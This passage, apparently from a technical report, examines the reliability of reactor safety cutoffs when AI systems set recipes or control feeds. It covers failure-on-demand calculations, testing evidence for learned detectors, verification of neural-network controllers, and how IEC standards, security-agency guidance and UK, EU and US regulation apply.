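The calculation counts dangerous undetected failures, which are faults that would stop the cutoff from acting and that stay hidden until the next proof test. If they occur at a rate λDU and the plant tests every τ hours, a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*, therefore give the PFD of a single set of equipment as

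PFD = λDU × τ / 2

With 2×10⁻⁶ failures per hour (one in 57 years) and a test every 8,760 hours, the PFD is about 0.0088, just inside SIL 2. Postponing the test by two months raises it to 0.0102, which is SIL 1. If the test is done every year but finds only 90 percent of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the PFD rises to about 0.017.

The failure rate covers the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve. Suppose the valve contributes 1.4×10⁻⁶ failures per hour, the sensor 0.5×10⁻⁶ and the logic 0.1×10⁻⁶. The valve then accounts for 0.0061 of the total PFD of 0.0088. A sensor that never failed would lower the total only to 0.0066. Adding a learned detector beside the sensor has the same limit, because every trigger has to close the same valve.

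### Redundancy and common causes

The plant could install a second set of sensor, logic and valve, so that either set can stop the feed. If the two sets fail independently and technicians test both on the same day, the PFD is (λDU × τ)² / 3, or about 0.0001. Multiplying the two sets' average PFDs gives 0.00008, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn that this shortcut is not conservative. It gives too low a figure because the chance of a hidden fault peaks in both sets at the same time, just before the test. Testing them six months apart, which a textbook chapter from the Norwegian university NTNU calls optimal staggered testing, would reduce the PFD to about 0.00006.

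These figures are too optimistic for most real equipment, because some causes disable both sets at once. Engineers usually model such failures with a beta factor, β, the fraction of dangerous failures that have a common cause. The second set doesn't protect against these common-cause failures, so they add β × λDU × τ / 2 to the PFD.

| Arrangement | PFD with independent failures only | PFD with β = 10% |
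|---|---|---|
| One set | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| Two sets, either can trip | 0.0001 | 0.00096 |
| Three sets, any can trip | 0.000001 | 0.00088 |

If 10 percent of failures have a common cause, the second set improves the PFD about ninefold instead of nearly ninetyfold, and the third adds almost nothing. The third set may do somewhat better in practice, since a cause that disables two sets can leave the third working. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, allow for this with a correction factor that depends on the voting arrangement.

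Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of a common cause failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. If sticky product coats every thermowell, the deposit is the root cause and the shared mixture is the coupling factor. A wrong calibration procedure can also make sensors in different places fail together. Reducing β, the share of failures that have a common cause, from 10 to 2 percent would lower the two-set arrangement's probability of failure on demand (PFD) to about 0.0003, a far larger reduction than adding a third set would give.

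### More demands on the same cutoff

The PFD is only half of the risk calculation. The other half is how often the plant needs the cutoff:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × PFD

With one demand every ten years, the single set leaves about 9×10⁻⁴ hazardous events a year, or one in 1,100 years. Suppose an AI system then shortens the feeds, and the reactor runs so close to its cooling capacity that it needs the cutoff twice a year. The same multiplication now gives 1.75×10⁻² events a year, or one in 57 years, which is a twentyfold increase in risk with the same cutoff.

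At two demands a year, the formula overcounts accidents. If two demands occur during the same hidden fault, it counts two accidents, although the first would probably destroy the reactor. Counting only the first gives about 10⁻² a year. The yearly proof test also becomes much less useful, because a demand will often expose a fault before the test does. The measure for this kind of operation is the average frequency of dangerous failures (the last column of the first table), which Rausand and Lundteigen describe in *Calculation of PFH*. The single set's 2×10⁻⁶ per hour falls in SIL 1, one level lower than before, because the plant now uses the same equipment differently.

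To bring the risk back to one event in 1,100 years, the PFD would have to fall to about 0.0004. The two-set arrangement with 10 percent common causes does not reach that. Making the AI system's recipes less demanding would probably cost less than rebuilding the cutoff.

### A reliable cutoff with the wrong limit

None of these figures accounts for a trip limit that is wrong for the recipe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the usual methods for calculating hardware reliability ignore design faults. In the two-hour feed example, a second set with the same limit would also close its valve too late.

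Suppose that one in twenty of an AI system's recipes releases more heat than the quench can absorb. If all recipes cause demands equally often, the chance that the emergency response fails is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0088, or about 0.058. Even with SIL 4 equipment, it would be about 0.05. The true figure is probably higher, since a recipe that is too energetic for the quench is also more likely to need it. If each such recipe causes five times as many demands as each of the others, these recipes account for 21 percent of all demands.

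Standards deal with design faults mainly by recommending stricter working practices for higher SILs. It is unclear how much reliability those practices add. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still cannot agree on what they can claim from following the practices for a given SIL.

### Counting failure-free demands

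A learned component, such as a runaway detector, does not wear out like a valve. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli note that a program is either correct or incorrect, and that chance enters through the inputs it receives. The PFD of a learned detector is therefore the share of realistic demands it would get wrong. The direct way to estimate that share is to test the detector on many such demands.

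A component that fails a fraction p of demands passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the PFD is below p, the tester needs enough failure-free tests to bring this probability down to 5 percent. For p = 0.01, that takes 299 tests. The last column assumes three-hour hardware-in-the-loop trials on a single rig.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free demands needed | Time on one rig |
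|---|---|---|
| PFD below 0.1 | 29 | 4 days |
| PFD below 0.01 | 299 | 37 days |
| PFD below 0.001 | 2,995 | 1 year |
| PFD below 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10 years |

Waiting for 299 real demands is impractical because, at one every ten years, they would take about 3,000 years to occur. By the same arithmetic, showing with 95 percent confidence that an AI system causes less than one demand in ten years would require 30 years of operation without a demand, or three years without one across ten identical reactors.

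A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the 0.01 claim from 299 to 473, provided nobody alters the component afterwards. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) estimates the failure rate instead of requiring no failures. If the true rate is half the limit, its formula gives about 770 tests for a limit of 0.01 and 7,700 for 0.001.

All these numbers hold only if the tests are independent and drawn from realistic conditions, and both requirements are easy to violate. Running the 16 combinations in the earlier test matrix 19 times each would produce 304 results, but if the AI system always responds to the same situation in the same way, the repeats add no evidence beyond the first 16. Other correlations between tests are harder to spot. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*,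 doubts that an assessor can ever be certain of independence and develops a method that allows for correlated results.

When an AI system chooses the recipes, making the tests match actual use is the bigger problem. Suppose a detector fails once in 900 tests on ordinary recipes and twice in 100 tests on unusually cool ones, an overall failure rate of 0.3 percent. If the AI system starts using cool recipes for half of all batches, the expected rate rises to 1.1 percent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes weighting each class of test by how often it occurs in use. *CUBICS* (2026) likewise estimates a separate failure probability for each situation. Both methods require a forecast of the AI system's choices, which can change with the price of a raw material.

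### Where testing stops helping

In the early 1990s, Littlewood and Strigini and Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the reliability people expected of the most critical software, such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour in an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini start from an observer with no prior knowledge who sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is then

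t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. It must run for 10⁹ hours without failure to have an even chance of lasting another 10⁹, unless the observer had strong grounds for confidence beforehand.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testing finds the frequent faults first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A good track record also gives limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded in all ten attempts so far, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is 11 in 12.

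Butler and Finelli calculate that testing for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight would take 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also examine having separate teams write several versions that vote, but showing that coincident failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the original claim. Three versions that each fail once in a million executions would together fail about three times in 10¹² if they failed independently. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and far more of their errors coincided than independence would predict. Two neural networks trained on the same simulated runaways seem even less likely to fail independently than programs by separate teams.

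A chemical reactor's cutoff has a much easier target. SIL 2 requires a PFD below 0.01, which the table above shows a single rig can demonstrate. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. In their example, each test takes a tenth of a second, and the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days if the system receives one input a month in operation instead of ten a second. They consider such systems outside the scope of their paper, but a cutoff that acts once in ten years fits the description well. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had never set a fixed numerical limit, and that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible.

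They added that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether a run ended safely, then limit the claim. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the reactor simulator has the chemistry wrong in a way that hides failures, and that the detector would then miss half of all real runaways. The expected PFD is at least 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, even after a million perfect simulated runs. Better calorimetry would reduce that figure, but more simulation would not.

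Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the plant so that it does not need extreme reliability claims for complex software. They favour separate, simple safety mechanisms, and cite a 1991 draft British nuclear guideline that set 10⁻⁴ as the best PFD anyone could claim for safety-critical software. A learned detector that can cause a trip but not block one fits this advice. Operators can claim only the PFD of the simple limit and treat the detector's earlier warnings as an extra benefit. To multiply the two PFDs, they would first have to show that the detector and the limit do not fail on the same demands.

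### Borrowing confidence from earlier evidence

Assessors usually start with some knowledge of the component. They may know how the developers checked the training data and how the component performed on a second simulator. Bayesian methods combine such prior beliefs with test results, but they normally require a full probability distribution for the unknown PFD, which few people could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs and uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with them.

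Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that certainty about a reliability claim is rarely possible. Even a small doubt can greatly increase the expected probability of failure on demand (PFD). If someone is 99 percent sure that a component's PFD is no higher than 0.001, the worst case is that the component fails every time if the claim is wrong. The expected PFD is then about 0.011, of which 0.01 comes from the 1 percent doubt.

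Tests are good at removing doubt about whether a component always fails, since such a component would fail the first one. The method reviewed in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) can be used to calculate how many tests are needed when an assessor already has some confidence in the component. Suppose the assessor can justify 80 percent confidence that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at most 0.001. The least favourable case consistent with this belief is an 80 percent probability that the PFD is exactly 0.001 and a 20 percent probability that it is just above 0.01. Reaching 95 percent confidence in a PFD below 0.01 then takes 173 failure-free tests, compared with 299 without any prior belief. With 90 percent initial confidence, 83 are enough. With 50 percent, it takes 326, slightly more than without any prior belief, because the two methods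 define confidence differently.

The reply to Littlewood and Strigini therefore works, but it is only as strong as the evidence for the 80 percent figure. Service records may support that figure for a valve design used for decades, but for a new neural network it may be little more than an engineer's impression, and the calculation would not show if the figure was too high.

A detector can miss a runaway or trip without cause, and a test log entry that only reads "detector error" doesn't show which happened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives conservative bounds both for assessors who know which type of failure occurred and for those who don't.

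Another option is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might cover 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may eventually make 10⁸ or more. Those tests cannot support a claim about the type's whole lifetime, but together with prior evidence that the software is free of faults, they can support a claim about the first six months with a few aircraft. Failure-free operation in that period then supports a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet. This bootstrapping suits aircraft because they fly every day. Six months of operation gives almost no evidence about the cutoff of a reactor that has one demand in ten years, although it gives some evidence about how often the AI system causes demands.

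### What retraining does to the record

Bootstrapping also depends on the software staying the same, and a retrained network may fail in new ways. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even for an ordinary bug fix, the possible harm has no upper limit, and only a long failure-free run can show that the fix was harmless.

Salako and colleagues say that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, which they consider arguably too strict. Small changes rarely make a system much worse, so the old system's record should be some evidence of the new one's reliability. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. In their example, an assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is no higher than 0.001 and 90 percent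 sure that the new system is no worse.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected PFD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 |

Without any tests, the old record is of almost no use, because the 10 percent doubt accounts for most of the figure. Ten tests rule out the worst possibilities. But given these beliefs, no number of further tests can bring the figure below 0.001, the bound for the old system.

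Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's record directly as the starting belief for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be at least as good. This is because an improvement can turn a poor system that the tests would have caught into a mediocre one that passes them. Retraining a detector on the runaway reactions it missed in testing could have this effect.

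Evidence gathered under old conditions can count for much less under new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves from winter to summer conditions with its software unchanged. With 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper names retraining as another change that puts old evidence in doubt, but leaves changes to the system itself for future work.

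A plant has a strong reason to freeze its AI system between planned updates. If it retrained a detector every month, the 37 days of trials needed to support a probability of failure on demand below 0.01 would not finish before the next version arrived. A system that keeps learning while it operates is harder still to assess, because assessors would have to show that every change it could make to itself is safe. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British nuclear regulator, describes this as likely to be infeasible in most cases. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) expect AI to be used inside a safety function only in rare cases, and in those cases they would add steps for monitoring the input data and deciding when to retrain.

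### Proofs about neural-network controllers

Tests only sample the possible demands, whereas formal verification aims to cover all of them with a mathematical proof. For a neural-network controller, the main technique is reachability analysis, which *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes as computing the set of states that a system can enter within a bounded time. For the semi-batch reactor, an analysis might start from every temperature between 78 and 82 °C combined with every accumulation up to 10 percent. It computes all the commands the network could give in those states, then all the states the reactor could reach before the next command, and repeats this to the end of the batch. If none of the reachable states is unsafe, the controller is safe from all of those starting points. The analysis can also run backwards from the unsafe states to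 find the states that lead to them.

The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the software calculates a larger one that is certain to contain it. This keeps the proof valid but can cause false alarms. Suppose the mixture is at 80 °C and its unreacted material could heat it by another 35 °C, so without cooling it can reach at most 115 °C. Over the next few minutes, the reaction warms it by 5 to 15 °C. The mixture is then at 85 to 95 °C, and the remaining material could heat it by another 20 to 30 °C. An analysis that stores these as two separate ranges has to allow for 95 + 30, or 125 °C, which is above the 120 °C limit. The real maximum is still 115 °C, because each degree of warming reduces the possible further heating by one degree.

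*POLAR-Express* (2023) attributes the poor results of simple methods to bounding the network's output and the plant's response separately, which ignores how the two interact. Its own method tracks the dependencies around the control loop and over many time steps. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, keep the faster interval calculations but embed the controller and the plant in one larger system.

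Progress on reactors is harder to demonstrate. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, illustrate their method on adaptive cruise control. The evidence for the controller of the T2-like reactor described earlier was simulated runs, not a reachability proof. A semi-batch reactor has few state variables, which makes the analysis easier, but its reaction rate is exponential in temperature and its batches are long. Zhang, Ruan and Xu observe that the errors of existing methods grow over time. A nine-hour feed with a command every ten seconds has 3,240 steps. If each step made the computed set of reachable states 0.1 percent wider, the set would be about 25 times too wide by the end.

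Engineers can establish some limits without analysing the network. Suppose an orifice plate holds the feed in the semi-batch example to the nine-hour rate, which adds at most 16.7 °C of heating potential per hour, and an interlock closes the feed below 75 °C. At 75 °C, the reaction consumes the accumulated reactant at a rate of 0.79 per hour, so the heating potential cannot grow beyond 16.7 / 0.79, or about 21 °C. With the trip closing the feed at 90 °C, the mixture cannot exceed roughly 111 °C after a cooling failure. This limit holds for any sequence of feed commands from any controller, so updating the network does not invalidate it.

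The argument holds only if the real reactor matches the model behind its numbers. A catalyst batch with half the usual activity would double the potential temperature rise to 42 °C and let the reactor reach about 132 °C. A stopped stirrer would let reactant collect with almost no upper limit, and a leaking steam valve would add heat that the calculation leaves out. Each of these faults needs its own measurement or interlock. Littlewood and Strigini consider it the fundamental weakness of proofs that they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world.

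A proof for a neural network controller also depends on the control frequency. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* analyses the same network at different fixed frequencies, and a proof for one command every ten seconds does not carry over to one every minute. The controller also has only an estimate of accumulation, so a proof that assumes it has the exact value does not apply to the real controller. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses verification when the state is uncertain, but someone still has to specify how large the estimation error can be.

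A proof can be worth more than thousands of simulated runs on the same model, because it also covers the cases between those tested. It is harder to quantify how much a proof should raise confidence in the real reactor. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often supposedly proved properties later turned out to be false.

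## What standards and regulators require

Standards and laws determine how much of this evidence a plant has to produce. Few of them cover both reactor cutoffs and AI, so a company has to work out for itself how the rules for each fit together.

### IEC 61511 and the safety function

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, and it applies the general principles of IEC 61508 to sites such as chemical plants and refineries. The set of parts IEC issued in February 2026 still contains the 2016 edition of the main requirements, as amended in 2017. The standard is voluntary, but British and American regulators treat it as good practice, so a company that departs from it should be ready to show that its own method is as safe.

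The company first analyses the hazards and decides how much risk reduction each layer of protection has to provide. It then writes a safety requirements specification, which records each safety function's trip limit, action, safe state, response time, SIL, and the expected causes and frequency of demands. Engineers design the equipment to this specification. Before the hazard is present, they validate the equipment against the specification, and an assessment team must review the work. At least one senior member of the assessment team must come from outside the design team.

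The table shows how some of these entries would change if an AI system shortened the nine-hour feed in the earlier example to two hours.

| Entry | Nine-hour feed | Two-hour feed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature after a cooling failure | 95 °C | 140 °C |
| Expected demands | One in ten years | Perhaps two a year |
| Safe state | Feed closed | Feed closed and the mixture quenched |
| Time from the trip limit to rapid decomposition | Not reached | Nine minutes |
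| Validation test of the old specification | Passes | Still passes |

IEC 61511's change control is weakest when a process change leaves the safety instrumented system unmodified. Before anyone modifies that system, the company has to analyse the effect on safety and return to the earliest step that the change affects. Shortening the feed to two hours doesn't modify the system, so the plant's own procedure for process changes has to recognise that the specification is out of date. The standard provides a partial backstop by requiring companies to compare the actual number of demands with the number they assumed. But that comparison would expose the shorter feed only after the cutoff had started acting more often, and one of those demands could end in an accident.

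IEC 61511 also lets a company credit a protective function in its ordinary control system, such as an automatic feed reduction at high temperature, with reducing the calculated risk by a factor of ten at most. A function credited with a larger reduction has to meet the full standard. If a control system failure starts the emergency, the company may count only one other protective function in that system, and that function has to be independent of the part that failed.

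This limit applies to the filters and supervisors described earlier. If a plant expects its AI system to cause two demands a year, an independent filter in the control system can reduce that figure to no less than 0.2 in the risk calculation, however many simulated runs the filter has passed. The cap described earlier on the claimed reliability of an ordinary control system also applies to the AI system. These rules are crude, but under them the company has to prove little about the AI system, as long as the separate cutoff is good enough for the recipes the AI system may choose.

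### The scale in TR 5469

IEC 61511 assumes that engineers can specify what a safety function should do and check that the software does it. This approach doesn't fully work for a neural network detector, because it learns its behaviour from data. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses this problem. It is a technical report, so it offers information but imposes no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

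TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. The full text, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defines three technology classes by how well existing methods can assure the technology:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
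- **Class III:** no known set of methods achieves it.

One product can contain several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III. A simple linear model whose parameters an engineer chose by hand may be entirely class I. TR 5469 does not assign a class to large language models, but class III seems most likely, because nobody can specify in advance what such a model should do for every input.

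The second part of the scheme is the usage level, which depends on the AI's role. At level A the AI runs inside the safety-related system, and at level B developers use it only while creating that system. Levels A and B each divide into 1 and 2, depending on whether the resulting function can make automated decisions. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. TR 5469 gives the example of a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. At level D, segregation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function.

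The four routes from the earlier section fit this scale roughly as follows, along with two other uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to an operator | C | The advice can change how often the reactor needs its trip |
| Optimiser that writes setpoints | C | It has the same effect, without an operator's approval |
| Learned controller | C, or A1 if the plant relies on it to prevent a runaway | A separate trip keeps the controller outside the safety function |
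| Agent that writes laboratory procedures | C, if the equipment has a separate safety function | Many laboratory benches have none |
| Model that proposes a trip limit | B1 | It shapes a function that later acts automatically |
| Learned detector that can trip but not block | C, or A1 if the company counts it towards the required risk reduction | Level C includes extra protection whose failure is not critical |

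Level C describes most AI-controlled reactors well, and it confirms that an AI system can matter to functional safety without being connected to the trip. But it puts a dashboard that suggests small steam savings on the same level as a network that moves the feed valve of a class 5 reaction. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, criticised this while TR 5469 was still a draft. It objected that the usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system and its application, and that the technology classes depend only on compliance with standards, although TR 5469 was written because the standards did not address AI. The published version still has both features, so a plant needs its own hazard analysis to decide how strict to be within level C.

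The scheme's example classification allows only models that finish learning during development, at every level except D, so a level C optimiser that keeps training on live plant data falls outside it. For class III, TR 5469 identifies no sufficient methods at level C either. Read strictly, this treats a language model that writes setpoints the same way as one inside the trip. The practical answer is probably to take no safety credit for the model and design the cutoff for the worst recipe it can select. The limits on what the model can select then become part of the safety argument.

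TR 5469 also does not cover the choice of recipe. It describes three steps of risk reduction, in order: inherently safe design, protective devices, and information for users. It offers methods only for AI in the second step. Choosing a slow feed or a dilute mixture belongs to the first step, where an AI system that proposes recipes has the most influence.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and does not recommend it at SIL 2 or above. A third edition is nearly finished. Voting on Part 1, the general requirements, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on November 13, 2026. Part 3, which covers software, reached the final-text stage on June 1, according to IEC's project record. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*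 gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new edition adopts the three classes from TR 5469 as "software technology classes", but the drafts differ on class III. In the Part 1 draft that IEC circulated in February 2025, the standard applies to class I, and to class II together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows SILs for the hardware that runs such software. In the Part 3 draft posted by BSI, the British standards body, the words "does apply to" are followed by class I, a semicolon, and "software technology class II and III". Read literally, this includes class III, but a phrase that would reverse the meaning could be missing. The entry had clearly not had a final edit, since it runs two words together and its clause numbers for the definitions don't match those in Part 1.

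The summary of changes in the final Part 1 confirms that the scope now deals with AI by technology class, but it doesn't give the rule for class III. The narrower reading is more plausible because Part 3 applies only together with Part 1, and it would be odd for a standard to allow certification of software for which TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods. Until the published text settles this, a buyer should be wary of a supplier who quotes a SIL for a device running a class III model, because the figure may refer only to the hardware.

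Class II software will depend on TS 22440. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance, and Part 3 examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, lists three subjects: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to design or verify safety functions. Reactors normally use the second arrangement. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of Part 3 on April 11, 2026, so at least the examples were still some way from publication then.

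Other changes affect AI less directly. The IEC draft of Part 3 has a mandatory annex on confidence in offline support tools, with measures for planning their use and classifying them. A language model that helps write trip logic could fall under these rules even though it never runs on the plant. A mandatory annex to Part 1 sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess a safety function. An engineer who used a model to draft a trip limit could not satisfy such a rule by using the same model to check it.

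The Part 1 draft also addresses the problem that Littlewood and Strigini raised about design faults. It accepts that the probability of such faults generally can't be calculated, but lets a company treat the reliability target as met if it has followed all the requirements. Experience with conventional software gives this rule some support, but there is much less experience with neural networks.

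### Joint guidance from the security agencies

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The lead agencies were America's CISA and Australia's ASD's ACSC, and the others included agencies from Britain, Canada and Germany. The guidance, which is not legally binding, warns operators of critical infrastructure that language models can produce plausible but false information and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

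The guidance does not define "safety decision". Raising a trip limit is clearly one, but shortening the feed time can also make the trip inadequate, even though it looks like a production decision. A company that applied the advice only to alarms and trips would miss that case, so it would do better to ask whether changing a setting can affect what the cutoff has to handle.

On the fallback, the agencies are more specific. They recommend:

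- a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control
- thresholds for switching to a non-AI system when the AI's performance or safety falls too low
- limits on active control by AI without a human in the loop
- the existing change management process for recommendations from an AI system that does not control equipment itself
- new entries in safety and incident procedures for the ways the AI system can fail, including how to bypass or replace it

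Switching to conventional control is sound advice for most equipment, but it does not remove the reactant an AI system has already fed. If the AI system failed at the end of the two-hour feed, the conventional controller would take over a reactor with 40 percent accumulation. The fallback must be able to handle the most dangerous condition the AI system is allowed to create. Manual control also requires operators who have stayed in practice, and the agencies warn that relying on AI can erode operators' skills.

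The agencies place predictive models mainly in the control and supervision layers, and language models mainly in business networks, where they work on data exported from the plant. They prefer connections that send data out without giving the AI system permanent inbound access. Such a connection would suit a system that only advises, but an optimiser that writes setpoints needs a path back into the plant. The agencies also acknowledge that current AI standards mostly concern office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards operational technology requires.

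### Britain: the same duty for any technology

British law sets goals and leaves the method to the company. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 does not mention AI, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says it applies regardless of the technology. A company whose AI system affects health and safety at work has to assess the risk, including cyber threats, and reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

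For the semi-batch reactor, that test could be demanding. An interlock that closes the feed when the stirrer stops costs little compared with the loss of a reactor, so a company that let an AI system shorten the feed without installing one would struggle to justify its decision. But the law does not specify how many failure-free trials an AI system needs, or when a retrained model requires a new assessment. The company has to justify its own answers to both questions, and may learn only after an accident that the regulator disagrees.

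HSE's project *Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications*, supported by the UK's AI Security Institute, has examined how AI interacts with process safety at major-hazard sites. HSE's account of its AI work gives no findings from the project. For 2026/27, HSE plans new guidance on how existing regulation applies to AI. It also plans to study how relying on AI for thinking affects people's performance in major-hazard industries. Operators who routinely approve an AI system's recipes would be an obvious group to study.

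### The European Union: when a safety component is high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest product requirements on high-risk AI systems. These requirements include risk management, technical documentation, event logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's first annex, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale or into service.

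The 2024 Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. The second part of this definition is broad enough to include some control software that nobody intended as protection.

The list includes pressure equipment. The Pressure Equipment Directive covers equipment designed for more than 0.5 bar above atmospheric pressure and sorts it into four categories of increasing hazard. Manufacturers can assess category I equipment themselves, but categories II to IV involve an outside body. The directive classes temperature and pressure switches that shut down a vessel to keep it within its limits as safety accessories. These normally belong to category IV, although an accessory made for a particular vessel may take that vessel's category. A learned detector sold as the temperature cutoff for a pressurised reactor would therefore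 normally be high-risk.

The duties for such products will apply from August 2, 2028. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them by a year. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates. Duties for the uses listed in the Act's third annex will apply earlier, from December 2, 2027. Those uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in chemical production.

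Under the 2024 text, AI in machinery follows the same two-part test, so its requirements would also apply from August 2028. But while negotiating the amendment, lawmakers considered moving AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers need to check the amended annex before relying on that date. In either case, the Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. It requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. It is debatable whether this covers a network that stops learning before sale.

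Most of the AI systems in the four routes would probably not be high-risk under these rules. An optimiser that a chemical company buys separately and connects to its control system is not normally a component of the pressure vessel, even if its settings determine whether the vessel survives a cooling failure. The Seveso III Directive, the EU's law on major accidents, is more relevant to such systems. It applies only to sites with large enough quantities of dangerous substances. These sites must review their safety management, and their safety report if they have one, when a process change could significantly affect major-accident hazards.

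### The United States: AI as a process change

The main American rule is the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.119. It does not mention AI, but it requires written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, except for a "replacement in kind", which meets the original design specification. Before a change, the company must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the time it needs and who must authorise it. The company must also train affected workers before the changed process starts. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule for processes that could harm people outside the site.

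Installing an AI system that writes setpoints would count as a change to technology or equipment. A new solvent or catalyst would count as a change to process chemicals, whoever proposed it. It is less clear whether a new version of the model counts as a change. A supplier would find it hard to defend calling a retrained network a replacement in kind, because the old specification probably doesn't describe the network's behaviour on every recipe.

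OSHA requires companies to record safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and plants generally treat a move within those limits as normal operation rather than a change. But two settings can each stay within their limits and still be dangerous together, as with the cool, fast recipe in the earlier test matrix. A company can close this gap by recording a limit on accumulation or MTSR and treating any recipe that exceeds it as a change.

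Requiring a full review of every new recipe would make an AI system that adjusts each batch impractical. The reasonable alternative is a single review that approves a tested range, the model version and the conditions for withdrawing it. OSHA's rule also affects models that draft hazard assessments, because it requires a team to carry out the process hazard analysis. The team must have expertise in engineering and operations and include at least one employee who knows the process. A language model can prepare material for the team but cannot replace it.

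The rule covers only listed chemicals above threshold quantities and flammable liquids and gases in quantities of 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2002 study of reactive hazards found that more than half of the 167 accidents it examined involved chemicals outside the OSHA and EPA process safety rules. A list of chemicals is also poorly suited to runaway reactions, because the danger often comes from combining substances that are fairly stable on their own.

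### Small reactors and research laboratories

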